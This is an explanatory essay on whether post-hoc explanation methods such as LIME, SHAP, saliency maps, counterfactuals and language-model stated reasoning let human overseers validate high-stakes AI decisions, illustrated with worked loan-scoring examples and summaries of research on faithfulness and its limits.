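# Whether post-hoc explanations let human overseers validate AI decisions in high-stakes settings

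## The claim, and how post-hoc explanations are made

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Much of the interest in it comes from work in which a person has to approve the system's recommendations. For example, a loan officer might open an application and see a score of 0.70, a recommendation to approve, and two reasons: steady income (+0.15) and low debt (+0.15). The loan can't go ahead until she signs, and she is accountable if it goes bad.

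Doctors, judges and officials use AI to help them read scans, assess risk and decide on benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) points out that AI does a growing share of the work while people remain responsible for the outcome. The explanations shown to these people are meant to help them take responsibility for work that AI has partly done. Financial regulators put a lot of weight on such explanations. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, treats explainability as essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

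The loan officer is an *overseer*, a person who can accept, change or reject an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. To *validate* a decision is to establish whether the recommendation is right in the case at hand, which is different from testing the system as a whole. A bank can run its scoring model over ten thousand old loans and find that it was right about nine in ten of them, but the officer still doesn't know whether it is right about the application in front of her.

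How hard the overseer's job is depends partly on the kind of model behind the score. An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose own computation a person can read and follow. Rudin (2018) gives a four-line example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It predicts arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm found this rule in data. Another of her examples is a points score. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and three items about prior arrests add a point each. The total, from −1 to 4, corresponds to a risk of between 11.9% and 95.3%. An overseer could redo that sum by hand, so the model itself serves as the explanation.

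Deep neural networks and forests of a thousand decision trees are nothing like this. Rudin calls such models black boxes, a term she also applies to a simple formula that a company keeps secret. People who want reasons from a black box have to get them another way, usually from a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of a model's output produced after the output, either by a method separate from the model's own computation or by the model describing itself. Some of these accounts are global and describe the model's general behaviour. The ones that matter to an overseer are mostly local, which means they explain a single output.

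### The argument

People who ask for explanations seldom spell out why an explanation should help an overseer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, come closer than most. Their opening example is a doctor with a model that predicts flu. Beside the prediction the doctor sees the symptoms that counted: sneezing and headache in favour, the absence of fatigue against. Doctors know things about flu, and so, the reasoning goes, a doctor who understands the model's grounds can use that knowledge to accept the prediction or throw it out. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

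1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. A faithful explanation lets a competent person tell a right decision from a wrong one.
3. People who receive explanations do tell right decisions from wrong ones in practice.
4. The trust that results follows the system's real reliability.

If all four claims hold, overseers can use post-hoc explanations to validate high-stakes decisions. But the claims are of quite different kinds, and evidence for one provides very little support for the others.

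*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, so in principle a researcher could assess it without involving an overseer. It is easily confused with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. When the loan officer reads "steady income" and nods, her nod is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

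Suppose the explanation is faithful and the model did count steady income and low debt. The officer still has to infer from this that the applicant will repay. Premise 2 is the assumption that she can, and whether it holds depends as much on what reasons can show as on the software.

Premise 3 is about behaviour, so testing it requires experiments. The usual worry is *overreliance*, which means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong. An officer could avoid overreliance by rejecting every recommendation, but she would then reject the correct ones too. A better target is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

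*Trust*, finally, is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers measure by questionnaire, while *reliance* is what the person does. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, between psychological confidence in a system and practical dependence on it. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, an officer who distrusts the system may still sign because there are forty files to clear before five o'clock.

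At least one good example supports the argument. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. But when they looked at the words behind an individual prediction, these included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier had a bad method of sorting posts, but not whether that particular post was about atheism, which is what an overseer deciding a single case needs to know.

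The argument often comes with a related claim that smaller, domain-specific models would be easier to explain and check. A model that handles only mortgages and takes a dozen inputs ought to be easier to explain faithfully than a giant general-purpose one, and a mortgage specialist ought to be well placed to judge its reasons. Some mathematical work gives this some support. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves for several popular methods that an explanation narrows down what the model might be doing only under assumptions about how simple or well-behaved the model is. But a small or specialised model is not necessarily a simple one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a network trained on just three facts about law students: race, earlier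 grades and entrance-exam score. It had 941 weights, and the paper describes even that as a challenge to convey.

### LIME

An invented lender is useful for comparing the methods. Its model looks at two facts about an applicant, $x_1$ for steady income and $x_2$ for low debt, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. Half of all applicants have a steady income and half have low debt, independently of each other. The score is

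$$f = 0.3 + 0.4\,x_1 x_2$$

and the system recommends approval above 0.35. There are only four possible applicants, each as common as the others:

| Steady income | Low debt | Score | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.7 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.3 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.3 | refuse |
| no | no | 0.3 | refuse |

The top row shows the officer's applicant. The formula is visible here, so there is nothing to explain. The methods below are for cases where the formula is hidden or has millions of terms.

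The first of them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. The idea behind it is that even a very crooked function looks fairly straight close up. LIME produces a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output, and it does so in five steps:

1. Describe the case in pieces that a person can understand. For a text these are its words; for a photograph, patches of similar pixels. The model itself may work with quite different features.
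2. Make a large number of variants of the case by switching off some of the pieces at random, so that a few words vanish or a few patches go grey.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to those weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

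$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $G$ is a family of simple models and $g$ is a candidate from it, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues turn the penalty into a plain cap on the number of words. The work is mostly step 3. With 5,000 variants, their laptop explained one prediction of a thousand-tree forest in under three seconds, while a single prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

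In the loan example, the variants are the four rows of the table, each used once, and a row's weight halves for every answer that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting line then has a coefficient of about 0.27 for steady income and the same for low debt. These coefficients are slopes, so the line rises by about 0.27 when either answer changes from no to yes. The line gives 0.66 for the applicant's own record, where the model gave 0.70, because a line can't follow a product exactly. A different weighting rule would have produced slightly different coefficients.

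### SHAP

The numbers on the loan officer's screen are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, using a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature as a player and the prediction as the payout, with the difference between this prediction and the average one divided among the features.

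To divide the payout, one has to know what each group of players would have earned alone. For a group of features $S$, Lundberg and Lee take this to be $v(S)$, the score that one would expect on average from knowing the features in $S$ and nothing else about the applicant. The share of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

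where $F$ is the set of all features and $M$ is how many there are. The bracket is the change in the expected score on learning feature $i$ when one already knows the features in $S$. The fraction in front is easier than it looks. Imagine learning the features one at a time, in every possible order; the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So a SHAP value is the average change that a feature brings, over all the orders in which one could have learned it.

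The loan has only two orders, which makes it possible to do the whole thing by hand. Somebody who knows nothing about the applicant should expect the average score. A quarter of applicants score 0.7 and the rest 0.3, so

$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac14 \times 0.7 + \tfrac34 \times 0.3 = 0.4$$

Now suppose that one learns only that the applicant has a steady income. Half of such people also have low debt and score 0.7, the other half score 0.3, and the expected score rises to 0.5. Learning only about the low debt has the same effect, because the formula treats the two facts alike. With both facts known the score is 0.7. The changes are therefore:

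| Order of learning | Change from steady income | Change from low debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| debt first, then income | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| average | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The formula gives the same result. With $M = 2$ both fractions equal one half, and for steady income

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.4) + \tfrac12(0.7 - 0.5) = 0.15$$

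In this model, neither fact has any effect without the other, so whichever is added second produces the larger change. Averaging over the orders divides their joint effect equally between them.

Adding the two values to the starting point gives 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, exactly the model's score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME's line, which gave 0.66, lacked it. The values apply only to this applicant, so a steady income doesn't add 0.15 for everyone who has one. For someone with a steady income and high debt, the same calculation gives +0.05 for the income and −0.15 for the debt, which brings the average of 0.4 down to that person's score of 0.3.

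Lundberg and Lee justify this division of the payout with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. The first is local accuracy. The second is that a missing feature receives zero. The third is that a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression can recover the Shapley values if one replaces its weights with particular others. The main change is that the record with every feature missing and the record with every feature present get infinite weight, which forces the line through the average score and the actual score.

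Two features make four groups, but twenty make more than a million, so in practice software samples some of the groups and estimates the rest. It also needs a way to treat a feature as unknown, because most models won't run with a blank in the input. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other people's records, as if the features were independent. They are independent for the invented lender, but in a real loan file income and debt are usually connected, and the shortcut can then create applicants who could hardly exist. Günther and colleagues define two separate versions, one that respects the connections between features and one that ignores them, and the two can give different numbers for the same applicant.

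### Saliency maps

In an image there is no short list of facts to score, only pixels. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images, in the form of a heatmap over the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made theirs from the gradient: for every pixel, how fast the score for a class ("dog", or in a hospital "pneumonia") would change if that pixel changed very slightly. If $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $I_0$ is the image, they compute

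$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

drop the signs, keep the largest value among a pixel's three colour channels, and draw the result as a picture. Bright pixels are those where the smallest change would move the score the most. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that engineers use in training, except that here the image varies and the network's weights stay put.

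Maps of this kind tend to be grainy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get smoother ones by stopping the backward pass earlier. The networks in question, convolutional networks, process an image in layers, and each layer holds a stack of grids, known as feature maps, that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer has patterns on the scale of object parts and still keeps track of where they are. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid $A^k$ in that layer and averages it over the grid's $Z$ cells to get a single importance weight:

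$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score. The formula adds up the weighted grids, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so that only regions that count in favor of the class remain. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the main networks in the paper, and the software stretches it over the original image. A radiologist might see a red patch on part of a lung, which shows the location but not how the network interpreted that part of the lung.

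### Counterfactual explanations

An attribution divides up the applicant's score. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, also about a loan, the bank refused you because your income was £30,000 and would have offered you the loan if your income had been £45,000.

To find such a statement, one runs the machinery of training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs come out right. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. With $x$ for the original case, $x'$ for the altered one and $y'$ for the output that one wants, Wachter and colleagues solve

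$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, and $d$ is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. In practice, they raise $\lambda$ step by step until the altered applicant's output is close enough to the desired one. They also start from several random points, since each may lead to a different counterfactual and a person may want to see more than one.

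The explanation depends heavily on $d$, which defines what counts as a small change. In their network for law students, they took a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance score of 48.0 and searched for the smallest change that would bring the student's predicted first-year grade down to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, and race held to a permissible value, the result was an entrance score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which no student has ever had. Grades run over a much shorter range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. When they divided each squared difference by how widely that variable spreads across the data, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an entrance score of 33.1. The distance they recommend trying first is the sum of the absolute differences, each divided by a measure of the variable's spread. It also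 tends to yield changes to a few variables rather than tiny changes to all of them, and a person can understand "fifteen thousand pounds more income" much more easily than twelve small adjustments at once.

At the invented lender, the obvious counterfactual for an applicant with a steady income and high debt is that with low debt, the score would have been 0.7 and the recommendation to approve. An applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt would need both changes.

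Wachter and colleagues wrote for the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or do better next time. The loan officer wants to know whether the refusal was correct. Wachter and colleagues also note that a counterfactual describes what a system's output depends on, and that the system's model of the world need not match reality.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

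A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text one fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. When a model is asked whether to approve a loan and why, it produces the explanation by the same process as the answer. *Stated reasoning* is the text in which a language model gives reasons for its answer, whether before or after the answer itself. Afroogh and colleagues call this self-explanation in their glossary.

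LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual searches are all procedures that somebody applies to a model. Another person with the same model and data can repeat the procedure and check at least some features of the result mechanically, such as whether SHAP values add up to the score. Stated reasoning involves no such procedure, since nobody has varied the input to see what happens and no equation ties the factors in the text to the output. But it can express things that a list of numbers can't, for instance that the income is steady but the contract ends in March, or that two documents in the file are inconsistent.

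A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons given before, often called chain of thought, can influence the answer because they are part of the text the model uses to produce it. Reasons given afterwards, usually called a rationale, cannot have influenced the answer, and only these are post-hoc in the strict sense. The overseer may not notice the difference, since both are written in fluent prose.

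### Why the methods spread

These methods are all fairly recent. Gradient maps date from 2013, LIME and Grad-CAM from 2016, and SHAP and counterfactual explanations from 2017. SHAP's immediate forerunner was *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extended an earlier Shapley-based method by Štrumbelj and colleagues. Afroogh and colleagues largely credit DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, with making post-hoc techniques mainstream. Its 2016 programme on explainable AI funded work on these techniques, and inherently interpretable models became, in their account, something of an afterthought. The European Union adopted its data-protection regulation in the same year, and companies began to think they might be legally required to provide explanations.

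Convenience probably mattered more than money or law. Developers can apply these methods to an existing model without changing it. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grad-CAM needs access to a network's internals but no retraining. A bank that has spent two years on a credit model would have to start again to build an inherently interpretable one, but it can add post-hoc explanations in an afternoon and keep the existing model's accuracy.

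Lenders seem to have found this attractive. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were already using AI. A law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, reports that 81% of the respondents using AI employed some explainability method, and that the most popular were feature importance (a general ranking of the inputs) and Shapley values. Supervisors have since started to build their own tools. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes the Hub's joint project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority to prototype explanation tools for the models that banks use in areas such as mortgage approval and fraud detection.

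A method that works on any model by comparing inputs with outputs does not examine the computation in between. It produces a second, simpler model of the first. Rudin objects that the second model cannot match the first completely, because if it did, the bank could use the second model instead.

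## Whether the explanation is true to the model

Rudin concludes from this objection that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", at least for some inputs. If an explanation model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an overseer reviewing a single case can't know whether hers is one of them.

Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can give a reason that played no part in the model's computation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond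 those correlations.

The objection is sound, but an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still be right about the applicant at hand. LIME approximates the model only around a single case, by fitting a line that can be nearly exact there and very inaccurate further away. An explanation can also leave things out and still be true. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is either true of the bank's model or it isn't, and anyone with access can find out by running the model once. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) raises the difficulty that partial statements may be all a person can take in about a function with millions of interdependent values. Some researchers use the quality of the local fit to measure how interpretable a model is, as AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes.

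This reply doesn't specify how large the neighbourhood is or who chooses it. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and the general version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model near the case. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they score a bad fit. The loan officer's screen shows +0.15 but not the neighbourhood or the scoring rule behind it.

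### Four studies of how the methods fail

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, drawing new maps at each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing sensible to learn. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, looked much the same after the researchers randomized the higher layers. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to any classifier.

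That resemblance probably helps to explain why such maps convince people, because an outline of the dog looks like evidence that the network recognised the dog. Rudin prints two almost identical maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Still, the 2018 result counts against particular methods, and passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it describes them correctly. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) reports that attributions also depend heavily on how the classification layer was trained, although that layer holds less than a tenth of the network's parameters.

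LIME and SHAP have a weakness of their own, because they run the model on artificial variants of the case, many of which don't resemble any real record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest provider could exploit this. They trained a classifier to recognise the artificial records and used it to switch between two decision rules. One rule decided real people's cases on race or sex alone, while the other used a harmless, unrelated feature to decide the artificial ones. Every real decision was discriminatory, yet LIME and SHAP mostly ranked the unrelated feature as most important. The explanations were accurate in a sense, but they described the model's behaviour on artificial records rather than on real people.

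The attack has to be deliberate, so it should worry an outside auditor more than a loan officer whose own bank built the model. But a provider may not need such an attack to mislead outsiders. Machine Learning for Science (2022), a research blog, points out that developers choose the explanation method's parameters, and that outsiders can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction.

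Explanation methods can also contradict one another when nobody is trying to deceive. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to models for four datasets covering tables, text and images. They compared each method's top-ranked features, including their order and signs, and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. Practitioners tended to resolve such conflicts by rule of thumb, such as choosing the method they liked best. Disagreement doesn't prove that all but one of the explanations are unfaithful, since methods that use different neighbourhoods in effect measure different things. But a person who receives only one explanation won't know whether another method would have given different reasons.

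In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied whether attributions can answer practical questions, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score. They considered attribution methods with two properties: the numbers add up to the gap between the score and a baseline, and the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both. For model classes as rich as neural networks, they proved that conclusions drawn from such attributions can be no better than random guesses. When someone uses the attributions to test for an effect, the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers may add up to no more than one, which coin flips would also achieve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about any particular bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, once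 the question is specific, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can do better.

### Two lenders, one explanation

It may seem odd that numbers which add up exactly to the score can leave so much open. A second invented lender shows how it happens. Its model uses the same two facts about the same population, again with approval above 0.35, but the formula is

$$g = 0.1 + 0.3\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$$

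| Steady income | Low debt | First lender, $f$ | Second lender, $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.7, approve | 0.7, approve |
| yes | no | 0.3, refuse | 0.4, approve |
| no | yes | 0.3, refuse | 0.4, approve |
| no | no | 0.3, refuse | 0.1, refuse |

The average score is 0.4 at both lenders. At the second, learning that the applicant has a steady income raises the expected score by 0.15, whether one learns it first or last, and the same is true of low debt. The officer's applicant therefore gets a score of 0.70, with +0.15 for income and +0.15 for debt, just as at the first lender. Both screens are calculated correctly and show the same figures, even though the two lenders disagree about half of all applicants.

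The difference could matter a great deal if the officer knows that the applicant's contract ends next month, so that "steady income" is out of date. The corrected score is 0.3 at the first lender, where the recommendation becomes a refusal, and 0.4 at the second, where the approval stands. She cannot tell from the SHAP values whether the correction would change the recommendation. LIME would give coefficients of about 0.27 at the first lender and 0.30 at the second, and she would read little into that difference.

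A counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two models because it gives the smallest change that would turn this applicant's approval into a refusal. That change is losing one favourable fact at the first lender and losing both at the second.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the newer title of their paper on simple functions, turn this kind of comparison into a general theory. They begin with a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model might be, as far as the person receiving the explanation knows. For the case $x_0$ there are then two sets to compare:

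$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{h \in \mathcal F : h(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{h \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : h \text{ has the same explanation at } x_0\}$$

Seeing the score narrows the candidate models to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and seeing the explanation narrows them to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. For example, an explanation that just repeats the score is perfectly faithful but useless, so faithfulness alone gives the first premise little support.

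Ruling out a few odd candidates isn't worth much either, so Günther and colleagues ask for more. They call an explanation informative if the surviving set is less flexible than the set before it, and they measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. To picture this measure, pick $n$ cases at random and toss a coin for each, writing down +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look through the class for the function whose outputs best match the coin tosses. Averaged over many repetitions, the quality of the best match is

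$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathrm{E}\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal F}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the tosses. A very rich class contains a function to fit almost any pattern of tosses, while a narrow class doesn't. An explanation is informative when $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly smaller than $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$.

In the loan example, suppose the officer knows the model is either $f$ or $g$, and take $n = 1$. For a random applicant, the best match uses the higher of the two scores on heads and the lower on tails, so the average match is half the gap between them. The gaps over the four rows are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.1, so the complexity is 0.05. The SHAP values fit both models, so the complexity stays at 0.05. If the first lender's counterfactual then eliminates $g$, only $f$ is left, so the heads and tails cancel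 and the complexity falls to zero.

When the bank uses $g$, the nearest refused applicant has neither a steady income nor low debt. But $f$ refuses that person too, so the statement "you would be refused with neither" fits both models. A guarantee that no smaller change would lead to refusal would rule out $f$. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual with such a guarantee strong and one without it weak. In practice, software searches for some nearby case with a different outcome, so the counterfactuals people receive are weak.

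The table below gives the main results, including some for *anchors*. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age over 30", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be any | Informative if the model is known to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | differentiable function, or polynomial | a function with bounded gradients that also change slowly, or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
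| SHAP | decision tree, however deep | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision tree, however deep | a tree of limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | deep tree, or continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a Lipschitz function if the altered case's score is given |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such failure on deep trees) | a tree of any depth |
| Strong counterfactual | (no such failure on the classes above it) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

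A Lipschitz function has a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. This limits the gradient's size, but that is not enough to make gradient explanations reliable, because the gradient could still change sharply between nearby points. Preventing this also requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is roughly a limit on curvature.

The proofs all rely on the freedom an explanation leaves in the rest of the model. A gradient depends only on the function's behavior right next to $x_0$, so a flexible function can have the required gradient there and remain free outside a tiny region. SHAP also leaves this freedom, even though it averages over a large part of the data, because it returns only one number per feature, and those numbers depend on an average for every group of features. With twenty features, there are twenty equations and more than a million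 unknowns. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of cases in tiny regions and still produce the required SHAP values. If the tree can have only a limited number of regions, this freedom runs out, and a counterfactual, for example, uses up one of them.

Lenders are unlikely to use a function contrived to curve at every point, but a loan officer can't confirm that from the explanation. Someone who already knows the model has to vouch for it. Günther and colleagues conclude that a person can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations unless the developer asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The theory's positive results are weaker than its negative ones. An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces flexibility at all, and Günther and colleagues can't yet say how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful. For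 instance, image classifiers can combine high accuracy with low curvature, but the class of low-curvature functions is still very large.

### Explanations that hold for a whole neighbourhood

If the model can't be simple, the provider can instead attest that the explanation holds for similar cases. Gradient explanations become informative once they come with a radius and a limit on how much they vary within it, even when the model could be any function with bounded gradients and no limit on curvature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a document that a bank or hospital could hand out.

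One of their cards explains a refusal by a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the counterfactual, the applicant would have to open a savings account and deposit 100 DM. She would naturally assume that a larger deposit would also work and that other changes in her circumstances wouldn't matter. The card confirms that a larger deposit would work, but it adds that the advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision. Without this information, the counterfactual was true but could easily have misled anyone who acted on it.

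SHAP values need more careful handling. In the medical example, a model predicts heart disease, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. A doctor can safely infer from this that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums separate contributions from single features. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the SHAP values for age rise in the same way, yet the patient's prediction falls when age alone increases. The SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age omits those changes. The second lender's model is additive, but the first lender's isn't.

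To check this, the card shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age is varied for each of the 50 most similar patients. The doctor can use the plot roughly as she would have liked to if the band between them is narrow, but not if it is wide. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, regards instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simple one. The cards suggest a narrower conclusion, that stability differs from case to case and a provider can measure it. But measuring it requires access to the model, so the overseer has to rely on the tests and honesty of someone with that access, as well as on the explanation.

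### The case for the methods

Defenders can point out that some of the older complaints concern approximation error, and that engineers have removed much of it. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that computes SHAP values exactly for tree models, without sampling feature groups. This is an improvement for a bank that uses a forest of decision trees, because the same applicant gets the same numbers every time. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity between the two lenders, whose SHAP values were already exact. Günther and colleagues also assume perfect computation throughout.

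It is better to check explanations across many cases. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness by two properties that one can estimate from a sample. Cases with the same explanation should get the same prediction (consistency), and so should other cases to which the explanation applies (sufficiency). The first lender would score poorly if it explained approvals only by "steady income", because it refuses half of the people who have one. A bank can run this check on its own records before an officer sees any explanation.

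Other tests delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) did this with a small language model on 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the log-odds fell by 4.80 with LIME, 4.71 with KernelSHAP (the general version of SHAP), and 4.14 with a ranking made by deleting one word at a time. Random rankings also produced smaller drops than LIME and KernelSHAP. This suggests that both methods pick up something about the model, though deleting one word at a time came fairly close.

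SHAP values can also be more accurate about how much a feature matters than about whether it raises or lowers the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model, then altered those features and measured the effects. For a linear predictor, the size of the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the study detected no correlation in direction. Features inside a language model are very different from income and debt. If the same result held for loans, though, the officer would have a rough idea of which facts mattered but couldn't rely on the SHAP values to determine whether each fact counted for or against the applicant.

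Tests of faithfulness can contradict each other too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures give conflicting results for the first lender's model. If the explanation is "steady income", removing that fact lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3, so the model depended on it. Keeping only that fact also lowers the score to 0.3, so it wasn't sufficient for the result.

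For the same loan, the ranking of LIME and SHAP depends on the test. One test switches off the applicant's income, her low debt or both, and compares the actual fall in her score with the fall that each method's numbers predict. LIME does better here, with an average squared error of about 0.018 against SHAP's 0.045. Another test checks whether the numbers reproduce her score, and SHAP does better, with 0.70 against LIME's 0.66. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass the second kind of test trivially. Shanklin and colleagues don't think that one of the measures must be the true one. The ordinary definition of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation is supposed to claim, which comparisons count and how to combine them, and in their view the setting has to justify those choices. The field hasn't agreed on them. In *Explainability Research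 Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas, a co-organiser of two workshops on the subject, complains that thousands of papers have produced no single definition or gold-standard test.

Checking explanations is harder for outsiders than for the bank. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who can query only decisions and explanations, and who pool the answers to look for contradictions. They can need an enormous number of queries, especially when each case has many features.

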